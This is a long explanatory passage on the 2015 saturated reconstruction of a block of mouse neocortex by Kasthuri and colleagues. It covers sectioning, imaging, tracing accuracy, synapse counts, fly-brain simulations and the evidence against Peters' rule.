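# Kasthuri et al. 2015: the saturated reconstruction of a block of mouse neocortex

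## What the study set out to do, and how the tissue was cut, imaged and traced

Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues (2015), in *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex*, mapped every cell part in about 1,500 cubic micrometres of mouse brain, about the size of a cube 11 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on a side. The tissue came from a young adult mouse's neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, in the part that handles touch. Most of the work took place in Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard University, and the journal *Cell* published the paper on 30 July 2015.

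A neuron, or nerve cell, sends signals along a thin fibre called an axon and receives them mostly on branching fibres called dendrites. A synapse is the junction where an axon passes a signal to another cell. The axon's side of the synapse contains a cluster of vesicles, tiny sacs of chemical transmitter. In the cortex, most excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, are on spines, small protrusions joined to the dendrite by narrow necks. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, fill some of the space in between. Light microscopes generally cannot distinguish these parts where they are packed together, so anatomists who want to see every synapse use electron microscopes. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them.

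Connectomes also interest people who hope for whole-brain emulation, in which a computer model built from a scan of a particular brain would reproduce what that brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the idea at length in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list mapping a brain's structure as one of three capabilities it needs, along with recording the brain's activity and running the model. Kasthuri and colleagues do not discuss emulation in their paper, so any bearing their map has on it is an inference from their figures. However, the paper's second author, Kenneth Hayworth, took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's report.

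### Why map a speck completely

Kasthuri and colleagues write that a synapse-by-synapse map of a whole mammalian brain would be "enormously expensive and difficult to justify" unless someone could first show that such data are worth having. There were cheaper alternatives. If the overlap of axons and dendrites under a light microscope were enough to infer which cells connect (an idea known as Peters' rule), huge sets of electron microscope images would be unnecessary. A large project to simulate the cortex was already relying on this kind of overlap. So the team picked a piece of cortex small enough to finish, mapped all of it at a resolution that shows single vesicles, and looked for anything that a coarser or less complete method would have missed.

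The reconstruction is "saturated" because the tracers assigned all the space inside cells to one cell or another. The more usual practice is to trace only selected neurons, which covers much more tissue for the same labour and recovers the connections among those neurons. But it doesn't identify every axon that touched a spine without forming a synapse there, and counting those contacts requires tracing everything. Statistical estimates provide even less detail. They use the shapes and densities of a sample of cells to calculate how many synapses to expect between two types of neuron, but they can't show whether a particular axon connects to a particular dendrite.

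### From tissue to images

Unstained tissue has very little contrast in an electron microscope, so the team treated it with osmium, then a chemical that binds more osmium, then osmium again. This loaded the cell membranes with heavy metal, and they appeared 6 to 8 nanometres wide. The stain also darkened a tubular structure that runs inside most unmyelinated axons (those without a fatty sheath), which helped the tracers follow the thinnest fibres. *Imaging ATUM ultrathin section libraries with WaferMapper* (Hayworth, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) describes the method's drawbacks. Thick, dark membranes make a synapse harder to recognise in any one section, though its three-dimensional context resolves most of the doubt. Most stains were also not designed to soak evenly through hundreds of micrometres of tissue, which is a problem for larger blocks.

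Until shortly before this work, microscopists collected ultrathin sections by hand on films a few nanometres thick, and they tended to lose some. The Harvard group built a machine to cut and collect the sections, the automated tape-collecting ultramicrotome, or ATUM. A diamond knife shaves a section off a block of tissue set in hard resin. The section floats onto a small trough of water behind the blade, where a partly submerged conveyor belt of plastic tape picks it up and carries it away flat. Kasthuri and colleagues cut 2,250 sections this way, at a rate of 1,000 a day, and collected them on about 6.5 metres of tape. They made each section 29 nanometres thick so that they could trace the finest fibres from one section to the next. Gaps in the series also make fibres harder to trace, but Hayworth and colleagues could tolerate one or two damaged sections in a hundred for most purposes, provided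 that these were not adjacent.

The team then cut the tape into strips, stuck the strips to silicon wafers and photographed the wafers to record where every section lay. Hayworth and colleagues call the result an "ultrathin section library"; 10,000 sections fit in a desk drawer. Because the wafers preserve the tissue, researchers can survey all of it coarsely, then return to a chosen spot for a finer look, stain it again if something is unclear, or share the wafers out among several microscopes. In the main rival methods, the microscope images the top face of the block, then a blade or an ion beam removes that face to expose the next, so researchers cannot return to it later. Hayworth and colleagues' software, WaferMapper, uses reference marks on each wafer to steer the microscope to the same anatomical spot on section after section.

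Kasthuri and colleagues scanned the sections at three resolutions. They imaged every section whole at 2 micrometres per pixel, which is enough for orientation. They then imaged a strip running from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter at 29 nanometres per pixel, enough to make out cell bodies and the borders of the cortical layers. They imaged only a small box inside the strip at the full resolution of 3 nanometres per pixel. Even in the box, detail is about ten times coarser in depth than across the image, because the thickness of the sections sets the resolution in depth.

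Sections land on the tape at slightly different angles and positions, so software has to shift and rotate each image to match its neighbours before the stack forms a solid volume. Kaynig, Vazquez-Reina and colleagues (2013), in *Large-Scale Automatic Reconstruction of Neuronal Processes from Electron Microscopy Images*, treat the alignment of large stacks as a separate research problem, and their tracing software starts from images that are already aligned. Alignment errors affect every later stage. For example, a fibre 50 nanometres wide that jumps 100 nanometres sideways between two sections looks like two fibres.

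### The nested volumes

The team worked on volumes of very different sizes, one inside another.

| Volume | Size | What the team did with it |
|---|---|---|
| All the sections | 0.13 cubic millimetres, or 130 million cubic micrometres | Cut it, collected it, imaged it at 2 micrometres per pixel |
| Strip of cortex | 500 micrometres wide, 1 millimetre long | Imaged it at 29 nanometres per pixel |
| High-resolution block | 40 × 40 × 50 micrometres, about 80,000 cubic micrometres | Imaged it at 3 nanometres per pixel |
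| Software-traced cube | 30.7 × 30.7 × 33.7 micrometres, about 32,000 cubic micrometres | Ran automatic tracing on it |
| Saturated volume | about 1,500 cubic micrometres | Traced everything in it |

The saturated volume is a little under 2% of the high-resolution block and about one part in 87,000 of the tissue on the tape. Press accounts confused these volumes. Wright (2015), in *From tiny slice, researchers lay bare beauty of mouse brain*, describes a sample with 1,600 neurons and 1,700 synapses that a machine cut into 2,250 sections and photographed. The 1,700 synapses are in the saturated volume, but the 2,250 sections make up the whole 0.13 cubic millimetres of tissue on the tape. The figure of 1,600 neurons is also wrong. It is almost certainly the sum of the 193 dendrites and 1,407 unmyelinated axons that Kasthuri and colleagues counted in the saturated volume, which are pieces of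 cells that extend beyond it. The sections were photographed by a separate microscope, not by the ATUM, which cut them. Harvard Molecular and Cellular Biology's summary, *Reconstructing the Brains Wiring Diagram*, gives the correct size for the reconstruction.

Some of the confusion comes from the paper itself, which gives slightly inconsistent figures. A stack of 2,250 sections, each 29 nanometres thick, is 65 micrometres deep, so a total volume of 0.13 cubic millimetres implies that each section covers about 2 square millimetres. The main text gives roughly 1 square millimetre, and a figure legend gives roughly 2.5. The volume of the high-resolution block is 80,000 cubic micrometres in one passage and 64,000 in another. These discrepancies don't affect the saturated volume, on which the biological results are based.

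That volume consists of three slightly overlapping cylinders, each about 600 cubic micrometres, around the apical dendrites of two pyramidal cells. Pyramidal cells are the most common excitatory neurons in the cortex, and the apical dendrite is the thick one that extends towards the surface. Cylinders 1 and 3 follow the dendrite of one cell, and cylinder 2 follows that of the other. The team chose this pair because the two dendrites run very close together and come from neighbouring cell bodies, so they might belong to the same small processing unit. The choice is sensible for studying how two similar cells share their inputs, but it means that the volume is not a random sample of cortex.

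### Colouring by hand

People traced most of the saturated volume using VAST, a program that Daniel Berger wrote in Lichtman's laboratory. *VAST (Volume Annotation and Segmentation Tool)*, by Berger, Seung and Lichtman (2018), describes a later and much fuller version. To trace an axon, for example, the tracer picks a colour, paints over the axon's outline in one section, and repeats this in the next. Each colour stands for an identity number, which the program stores for every painted point. A quicker alternative is to click a string of points down the middle of a fibre and join them into a skeleton. Skeletons are good for finding out where a long fibre goes, but they do not record its volume or surface. Kaynig and colleagues prefer complete colouring because it preserves fine structures such as spine necks, on which the connections depend.

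Tracers also painted the synapses as a separate set of labels, each overlapping the two cells that the synapse joins. A script could then use the cells' colours to identify the axon and dendrite under each label, which gave the wiring more or less automatically.

Kasthuri and colleagues checked the accuracy of the colouring in two ways, both in a cylinder of about 500 cubic micrometres around one apical dendrite. First, they used a script to search for "orphans", coloured fragments with no parent axon or dendrite, which a tracer leaves behind after losing a fibre. They found none among 568 spines and 601 terminal axon branches. Second, they compared results from two experienced tracers who had worked independently. The two agreed on the parent dendrite of 565 of the 568 spines and the parent axon of 598 of the 601 axon branches, more than 99% in each case. They then resolved all six disagreements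 together.

The agreement between the two tracers is good evidence that the images are clear enough to read. It is not quite a measured error rate, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake, and Kaynig and colleagues remark that human experts sometimes miss spine necks. But an error would go undetected only if both tracers made it, and there is no sign that this happened often.

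Astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells, push thin, irregular sheets between the neurons, and the experts could not agree on how many of these fragments were connected to one another. The tracers coloured the glia too, so the reconstruction still counts as saturated, but its division of glia into individual cells is less certain than its division of axons and dendrites. This has little effect on a map of synapses between neurons.

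### What the software got right and wrong

Tracing the entire high-resolution block by hand would have taken about two years around the clock, so the team also developed automatic segmentation, software that labels each pixel with the cell it belongs to. Their suite of programs, RhoANA, first estimates the probability that each pixel lies on a membrane. It then divides each image into regions along the likely membranes and matches regions in successive sections that are likely to be slices of the same cell. It does this in separate blocks, which many computers can process at once, and then stitches the blocks together. To train it, the team coloured several small volumes of about 150 cubic micrometres by hand.

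Kasthuri and colleagues used an older method of finding membranes, built from many decision trees, on the large cube, and a deep neural network on a smaller region around one of the two apical dendrites. In single images, the neural network version labelled 92.6% of the pixels correctly and got 87.6% of 92,747 cell profiles right, where a profile is the outline of one cell in one section. Accuracy was much lower in three dimensions, where there are two kinds of mistake. A split error divides one cell into several objects, which an editor repairs with a merge operation. A merge error fuses several cells into one object, which is repaired with a split operation. Kasthuri and colleagues estimated that each cubic micrometre needed about 5.8 merge operations and 0.9 split operations. The saturated volume has roughly one synapse per cubic micrometre, so there were about six repairs for every synapse.

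Errors accumulate from section to section, which partly explains why images that are more than 90% right can still yield poor tracings. To follow an axon, the software has to identify it correctly in every section it crosses. If the probability of doing so in each section is 0.876 and errors are independent, the chance of following a fibre through *n* sections without a mistake is 0.876 to the power *n*. That is 27% after ten sections and about 1% after 34, or one micrometre of tissue. The software does better than this because real errors are not independent and it repairs some of them by comparing neighbouring sections, but the chance of an error-free tracing still falls quickly with length. Kaynig and colleagues ran an earlier version of RhoANA on a cube of mouse cortex 30 micrometres on a side and found 93 objects that crossed from one face to another with no obvious error. A single face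 of that cube would show more than 5,000 profiles at the density that Kasthuri and colleagues measured, 6.4 per square micrometre.

The location of the errors also matters. A score that counts pixels gives most of its weight to large objects, which are easier to reconstruct. Kaynig and colleagues found higher error rates for small regions, which tended to fuse with their neighbours. Spine necks are the thinnest parts, down to 25 nanometres across, and are easily confused with the gaps between cells. A neck that runs parallel to the cut can lie within one or two sections. On a test dendrite, the software reconstructed none of the spines correctly, although two needed only a single repair.

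A break in a spine neck affects only a few pixels and barely changes the score, but in the wiring diagram it disconnects the synapse on that spine from its dendrite. A merge error can do more damage because it assigns one cell's synapses to another. Kaynig and colleagues show a cell body that their software had fused with three unrelated fibres. Kasthuri and colleagues argue that the most important measure is the accuracy of the connectivity matrix, the table of which axon contacts which dendrite. They judged it premature to produce this matrix with software alone.

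The output was useful as a first draft, however, and for cylinder 3 the team corrected it instead of colouring the cylinder from scratch. This proofreading was practical because most of the errors were easy to fix. Nearly seven in eight of the necessary repairs involved joining two pieces of a cell, which takes a click on each in Mojo, the group's editing program. Separating two fused cells takes more care, because the editor has to scribble on both to show the program where one ends and the other begins. Even so, at the estimated rate, a cylinder of 600 cubic micrometres needs about 4,000 repairs. The figures for agreement between tracers come from hand colouring, so they do not directly measure the quality of this edited cylinder.

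The number of repairs also depends on what counts as an error. Knowles-Barley, Kaynig and colleagues (2016), in *RhoanaNet Pipeline*, tried an improved version of the software on the same data and found that a stretch of dendrite 13.1 micrometres long still needed 131 merge and 23 split operations. They counted only errors larger than 0.0054 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube about 175 nanometres on a side. A lower threshold would raise the total. Some threshold is unavoidable, because two experts never draw a boundary in exactly the same place, but it makes error rates from different papers hard to compare. The 2016 count also covers one dendrite, while the 2015 count covers everything in a volume, so comparing them would not show how much the software had improved.

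The team put its images, hand-made labels and software online, and parts of the dataset were used in a public segmentation competition, where groups could compare rival programs on the same tissue. Automatic tracing has improved a great deal since then, but Zanichelli and colleagues still listed proofreading as an important bottleneck in 2025, especially for mammalian neurons, which are large and have complicated shapes.

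## What the tissue contained, and what such a map cannot show

After the tracing, Kasthuri and colleagues entered every object in the saturated volume into a database, along with its synapses and many of its internal parts. These are the main counts.

| Part | Count | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrites | 193 | 92% have spines, the rest are fairly smooth |
| Unmyelinated axons | 1,407 | 93% excitatory, most of the rest inhibitory |
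| Spines | 1,425 | |
| Synapses | 1,700 | |
| Vesicles | 162,259 | Cylinder 1 only |
| Objects that were hard to classify | about 20 | |

The team distinguished excitatory axons from inhibitory ones by the appearance of their synapses. The receiving side of a synapse has a dark layer of proteins, the postsynaptic density, which is thick at excitatory synapses and thin at inhibitory ones. Five axons had swellings full of vesicles but formed no ordinary synapses. Neurons took up 92% of the space inside cells, and glia took up most of the rest. If cylinder 1 has the same density of synapses as the whole volume, it contains about 240 vesicles per synapse.

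The saturated volume is about three billionths of a mouse's brain and roughly the size of one large cell body, yet parts of up to 1,600 neurons pass through it, or fewer if some of the pieces are branches of the same cell. So many fit because most of a neuron's length consists of extremely thin fibres. Based on the density the team measured, the average profile (the cross-section of a cell part in a slice) has the area of a circle less than half a micrometre wide, and one slice through a cube of this volume would contain about 800 profiles.

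By comparison, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its connectome includes each of them from end to end. In the mouse volume, an average axon forms only 1.2 synapses and an average dendrite receives about nine, whereas a whole pyramidal cell receives thousands. The team followed all 193 dendrites into the surrounding high-resolution block and traced 30 of them back to a cell body. Nobody knows where the signals in most of the axons come from.

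### Counts that disagree

The paper's figures for synapse density are inconsistent. Its totals, 1,700 synapses in 1,500 cubic micrometres, give 1.13 synapses per cubic micrometre. Its text gives one synapse per 1.13 cubic micrometres, which would mean about 1,330 synapses in the volume. The text almost certainly inverts the ratio. The first density is 28% higher than the second, which matters to anyone scaling the figure up to a whole cortex. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, detected 3.2 million synapses in a block of mouse visual cortex about 2,100 times larger. Their density of 1.03 per cubic micrometre falls between the two values, though it comes from a different area and layer.

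The paper also states that 94% of excitatory synapses were on spines, but the fraction printed beside this figure is 1,406/1,700, or 83%. Most likely, the 1,700 includes inhibitory synapses and is the wrong denominator. The percentage would be right if about 1,496 of the synapses were excitatory. A smaller error is that the five axons without ordinary synapses are given as about 0.5% of the total, when they are 0.36%. Neither discrepancy changes the general finding that the great majority of excitatory synapses are on spines.

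### Whether size reveals strength

Modeling a circuit requires knowing where each synapse is and how strongly it affects the receiving cell. Electron microscope images show structure, so strength would have to be inferred from it, and structure may not be a good enough guide.

Kasthuri and colleagues found that larger spines tend to have larger postsynaptic densities (a correlation of 0.77) and more vesicles on the axon's side (0.58). A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that one measurement can be calculated exactly from the other. Synapse size is plausibly linked to strength because larger postsynaptic densities contain more of the receptors that detect the transmitter, a finding that *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* cites from several earlier studies.

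Direct evidence has to come from experiments that measure both a synapse's size and its electrical effect. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite three such studies, the latest by Holler and colleagues (2021), to support their statement that spine volume correlates well with strength. They add that the total size of the synapses between two cells approximately predicts the strength of the whole connection. This suggests that a map could be used to estimate strengths, although the estimates for individual synapses could still be wrong.

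Kasthuri and colleagues also looked for signs of past activity in the tissue. Sometimes one axon forms two or more synapses with the same dendrite. These synapses have received the same signals and been exposed to roughly the same responses from the receiving cell, so they should resemble each other if activity determines how large a synapse grows. Of the features the team compared, only spine volume was significantly more similar in these pairs than expected by chance.

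This is modest evidence on its own, but others have found the same effect. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* reports 17 such pairs among 287 synapses in rat hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The spine heads in these pairs matched so closely that 17 random pairs would match as well only once in 5,000 tries. Pairs from two other rats showed the same pattern.

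The paired synapses in these studies were close together on the same branches, so they may have resembled each other because synapses within about 10 micrometres can influence one another directly. Dorkenwald and colleagues could test this because their block was large enough to contain synapses between the same two cells that were on different branches and more than 100 micrometres apart. They found 160 cases in which one pyramidal cell formed exactly two observed synapses with another. The two spine volumes had a correlation of 0.42, and the resemblance was, if anything, stronger in the more distant pairs. Pairs that shared only the axon or only the dendrite showed almost no resemblance, so it seems to depend on the particular combination of sending and receiving cell.

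A correlation of 0.42 is still low, since the size of one synapse accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other. Dorkenwald and colleagues fitted a model in which each synapse is in either a "small" or a "large" state, and sizes also vary within each state. The two synapses in a pair were usually in the same state, but the remaining variation in their sizes was unrelated. They suspect that much of it comes from spontaneous fluctuation. Soltanipour, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of Hebbian plasticity in the nanoscale morphodynamics of cortical spines*, likewise describe spines in the intact brain as continuously changing size and shape. If so, some of the detail in a very precise map reflects when the animal died and not anything it had learned. The two-state pattern also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included axons from unidentified cells, and most axons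 in Kasthuri and colleagues' volume come from such cells.

### What is missing from the images

Whether these gaps matter depends on what the map is for. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was absent.

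The most obvious gap for an emulation is molecular. Electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) are in a cell's membrane. Receptors help determine how strong a synapse is and how long its effect lasts. Ion channels determine how easily the cell fires, so two neurons with identical shapes and inputs can behave differently. Some newer methods label molecules in the same tissue whose wiring is mapped, but Kasthuri and colleagues' images have no such labels.

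Neurons also signal without synapses. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides spread through the fluid between cells and change how whole groups of neurons respond, for example when an animal is hungry. The five axons with vesicles but no ordinary synapses may signal this way, but the images can't show what they release or which cells respond. The chemical treatment that preserves the tissue also shrinks the fluid-filled space between cells, which made up 6% of the volume, less than half its share in a living brain. Anyone modelling how chemicals spread would have to correct for this.

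Kasthuri and colleagues found no electrical junctions, also called gap junctions, which let current pass directly from one cell to another. This isn't much evidence about the cortex in general, because such junctions mostly link inhibitory neurons there, and only about 15 of the 193 dendrites were of the smooth type typical of those cells.

A map of dead tissue doesn't show which neurons were active or when. Zanichelli and colleagues want recordings of activity to set the values in a model that wiring doesn't determine, and to check the finished model against the animal. It is very rare to have both recordings and wiring from the same individual, but Dorkenwald and colleagues had imaged the visual cortex of their mouse while it was alive. Many different models may fit the same recording, so Zanichelli and colleagues also call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure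 the effect.

A single map also can't show the rules by which synapses change. The matching pairs are consistent with a rule in which synapses between two cells strengthen when the cells are active together, but other rules would produce them too. Without the right rule, a model might reproduce a brain's responses at one moment and then fail to learn as that brain would. Nobody has established how much of this missing detail an emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an empirical question.

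### Running the wiring of a fly

Simulating the mouse volume cannot answer that question, because nearly all its inputs come from outside and its outputs leave it. The fruit fly is a better test, since researchers have mapped its whole brain and know many of the neurons that carry signals in and out.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a model of 127,400 fly neurons that includes very little besides their wiring. Every neuron follows the same two equations, d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − *v*)/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5, where *v* is its voltage above rest in millivolts, *g* is its incoming signal and time is in milliseconds. The signal therefore fades faster than the voltage leaks away. When *v* reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike changes *g* in every neuron downstream by 0.275 millivolts per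 synapse, upwards for excitatory cells and downwards for inhibitory ones. With these settings, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The only free parameter in Shiu and colleagues' model is the 0.275, and they trained nothing. The model uses slightly more than wiring, because it also has to specify which neurons are inhibitory. Software predicted each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses in electron microscope images, so the images do yield some molecular information.

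When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube) fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The behaviour therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network's size and overall mix of connection strengths.

They also checked the model against living flies, using light to activate or silence particular neurons. Of 164 predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. A screen of 106 cell types somewhat inflates that figure. Only 14 of them made flies extend the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87% on the screen. Without the screen, the agreement is 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one free parameter.

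Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to make by counting synapses between pairs of cells. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron involved in grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. A model built from a map without those three cells would make the wrong prediction, which is a good argument for complete maps.

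The model's failures match the gaps in the images. Phantom, a cell type that triggers feeding in real flies, did nothing in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and may work by silencing another inhibitory cell that normally suppresses feeding. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model also missed the role of Usnea. When the team disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cell had been switched off, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptide signalling, which the model leaves out. The model also gives every synapse the same strength, using the number of synapses in place of their size. According to *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, two connections with equal counts may differ in strength.

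Philip Shiu, also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, now leads engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that joined this brain model to a simulated body. The company describes the work in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory input to the brain model and reads the activity of a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000.

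The brain model determines when the fly turns, grooms or feeds, but separate controllers move the legs, which their makers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The Eon team chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the body. They call the visual signals "decorative" because these have little influence on what the fly does. They also write that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

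That is more cautious than the company's publicity. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon had announced an "uploaded" fly brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told the magazine that a random network connected to the body in the same way might also produce walking. Shiu conceded that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

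In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) fed signals from a simulated fly's body at random into a model of the worm's 302 neurons, then trained a separate network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. Only the added network learned, and they argue that random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the animal, at least when the link between brain and body was trained. This objection applies to the walking of Eon's fly, but much less to the 2024 feeding results, which involved no training and disappeared when the connections were shuffled.

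Even so, few of the popular demonstrations include that kind of control. In September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome, people posted videos of fly brains apparently playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code he could find and concluded that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

A stricter approach is to train nothing and record where the wiring fails. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) does this with a map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. In that model, a pathway carried signals when it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input. The failures came from a missing electrical synapse and missing ongoing activity. The missing activity is probably also why Phantom did nothing in the 2024 model.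 *The cyborg fly* (2026) also uses synapse counts as strengths. It includes only a few electrical junctions, needs an engineered stand-in for walking, and has no neuromodulation, and its synapses never change.

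## Whether closeness between nerve cells predicts connection

In the 1970s, the anatomists Peters and Feldman studied the axons that carry visual signals to the rat's cortex from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. They suggested that these axons form synapses with the dendrites around them in proportion to how much of each kind is there, without preferring particular partners. Braitenberg and Schüz later named this idea Peters' rule and extended it to the whole cortex. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits* quotes Braitenberg as saying that his calculations hold only if synapses between cortical neurons "are made entirely by chance".

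People use the name "Peters' rule" for claims at different scales. According to *Mechanisms Underlying Target Selectivity for Cell Types and Subcellular Domains*, Peters was writing about averages over cell types. The claim is that if the axons of one type and the dendrites of another fill the same layer, the two types connect in proportion to their overlap. A light microscope is enough to check where the types overlap, even using cells from different animals. A stronger claim is that the more two particular neurons overlap, the more synapses they share. The strongest claim is that every touch, a place where an axon passes immediately next to a spine, is equally likely to be a synapse. Touches are generally visible only in an electron microscope. The claim about types could be true even if the claim about touches is false, because it concerns only averages.

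Anyone who wants to model a brain without imaging every synapse needs to know which of these claims is right. The leaders of the Human Brain Project, a large European programme to simulate the brain, hoped to collect the shapes of a sample of neurons, pack copies of them into a virtual cortex and compute the wiring. Earlier studies of the retina and the hippocampus had found that closeness did not fully predict connection. But both structures evolved before the neocortex, and Kasthuri and colleagues thought that neurons there might have their own mechanisms for choosing targets, so nobody knew whether closeness was a better predictor in the neocortex.

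### The argument from redundant synapses

About nine excitatory axons touch each spine in the mouse tissue, and the spine usually forms a synapse with just one of them. Knowing which axons touch a spine is therefore enough to rule out more than 99% of the roughly 1,300 excitatory axons in the saturated volume, but not to tell which of the remaining nine or so forms the synapse.

The fact that most touches form no synapse is weak evidence against the rule. If nine axons touch a spine that has room for one synapse, eight will form none there, whether or not chance decides which one connects. The better test is whether chance does decide. To find out, Kasthuri and colleagues examined redundant synapses, meaning any synapse beyond the first between the same axon and the same dendrite.

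If chance decides which touches become synapses, the real arrangement of synapses is only one of many that were equally likely. In each of these arrangements, every synapse sits at a touch, and each axon and each spine has the same number of synapses as in the real tissue. The real arrangement should therefore have a typical number of redundant synapses. If it has far more than the others, something besides touching and chance must have affected the wiring.

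As a simple example, suppose two dendrites have two spines each, and two axons each touch all four spines. Each axon makes two synapses, and each spine receives one. There are six ways to divide the spines between the axons. In two of them, each axon has both its synapses on one dendrite, which makes two redundant synapses in total. In the other four, each axon has one synapse on each dendrite, so none is redundant. Chance alone would therefore produce an average of two-thirds of a redundant synapse per patch. Finding two in one patch would mean little, since that happens by chance a third of the time. The probability of finding two in each of ten separate patches by chance is about one in 59,000.

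The real data had 7,505 touches and 1,037 synapses, about one synapse for every seven touches. That is fewer touches than nine per spine would give, probably because the two figures come from slightly different sets of spines. Kasthuri and colleagues had a computer shuffle the synapses among the touches while keeping the number of synapses on each axon and each spine fixed. They fixed these totals because an axon that makes many synapses is more likely to form two on the same dendrite than an axon that makes few, even if it has no bias toward that dendrite. The shuffle also leaves the touches unchanged, so an axon that runs alongside a dendrite and touches five of its spines still touches all five in every trial.

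The tissue had 78 redundant synapses. The shuffled versions had a median of 52, and none of the 80,000 reached 78. Random choice among touches therefore explains the connections in this piece of cortex very poorly.

The effect is small, though, despite its statistical strength. Chance and geometry account for about 52 of the 78 synapses, leaving an excess of about 26, or 2.5% of the 1,037. The result shows that the choice is not purely random, but this test does not rule out chance as the reason most individual synapses in this volume formed where they did.

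### Following the axons further

The team also tested a prediction on synapses that were not part of the original count. If an axon's first synapse on a dendrite reflects some affinity between the two, the axon should be more likely to connect to that dendrite again elsewhere, whereas an accidental first synapse would not predict further connections.

Kasthuri and colleagues took 63 axons that connected to a dendrite inside a cylinder and 63 that only touched it, and followed both groups outside the cylinder. There, the axons that had connected made 11 more synapses on the same dendrite, while those that had only touched it made one.

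If the groups were equally likely to make each of these 12 synapses, the split would behave like 12 tosses of a fair coin. Twelve tosses have 2¹², or 4,096, possible sequences, of which 12 give 11 heads and one tail, and one gives 12 heads. The probability of a split at least this lopsided in favour of the connecting axons is therefore 13/4,096, the test's p = 0.003. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction would double it to 0.006.

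The coin-toss calculation makes two assumptions that could be wrong. It treats the 12 synapses as independent, so if a single axon made three of them, the evidence is weaker than it looks. It also assumes that both groups had equal opportunities outside the cylinder. An axon that runs parallel to a dendrite will probably touch it again, and such axons might be more common in the connecting group. If that group had twice as many opportunities, the probability of the same split would be about 0.05, and with four times as many it would be an unremarkable 0.27 or so. The shuffle does not have this weakness because it counts every touch. The two tests are more convincing together than the second would be alone.

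### How far the refutation goes

In their summary, Kasthuri and colleagues write that they "refute the idea that physical proximity is sufficient to predict synaptic connectivity". That seems right for touches at this site. Tracing errors could create false redundancy by joining two axons into one, but the tracers agreed closely, so such errors are unlikely to explain 26 extra synapses.

Generalising is harder because the tissue came from one site in layer 5 of one mouse, and the team did not pick it at random. The sample of 193 dendrites is also less informative than its size suggests, since most of them only pass through a corner of the volume. An axon has few chances to connect twice with a dendrite that has only a handful of spines there, so the redundant synapses probably come disproportionately from a few dendrites with many spines. A different site could show a larger excess or none.

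The tests also don't identify why an axon forms synapses with some of the dendrites it touches and not others. Harvard University's summary of the paper describes axons as having "preferences" for the spines of some dendrites over others that they touch equally. Such preferences may exist, and they might depend on molecules that mark certain cells as partners. But an axon might also connect to a dendrite by chance, after which a second synapse forms more easily because the two cells now tend to be active together. Differences between touches could also explain the result. The shuffle treats a glancing contact the same as a broad one next to a swelling full of vesicles. If broad contacts between the same two cells tend to occur together, they would produce extra redundancy without any preference.

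The tests also rule out only one statistical model, in which touches become synapses at random. Other models may still predict wiring from shape and position, and a group that depended on such models published one within three months.

### Pruning the touches

Reimann, King and colleagues (2015), in *An algorithm to predict the connectome of neural microcircuits*, describe the method of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a piece of rat cortex. They placed about 32,000 digital neurons in a virtual column and found about 600 million places where an axon came close to another cell. They used a looser standard of closeness than the mouse study, allowing a gap of up to 2.5 micrometres for excitatory synapses because a spine or a slight bend in the axon could bridge it.

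Turning all of these touches into synapses would have given the axons far too many, so Reimann's team first tried keeping about 4% of them at random, the simplest form of Peters' rule. This gave the right number of synapses but the wrong pattern. Most connected pairs of neurons shared a single synapse, whereas recordings from real cortex show that about 90% of nearby pairs are unconnected and the rest share several synapses. Reimann's team therefore agrees with Kasthuri et al., on different evidence, that random choice among touches fails.

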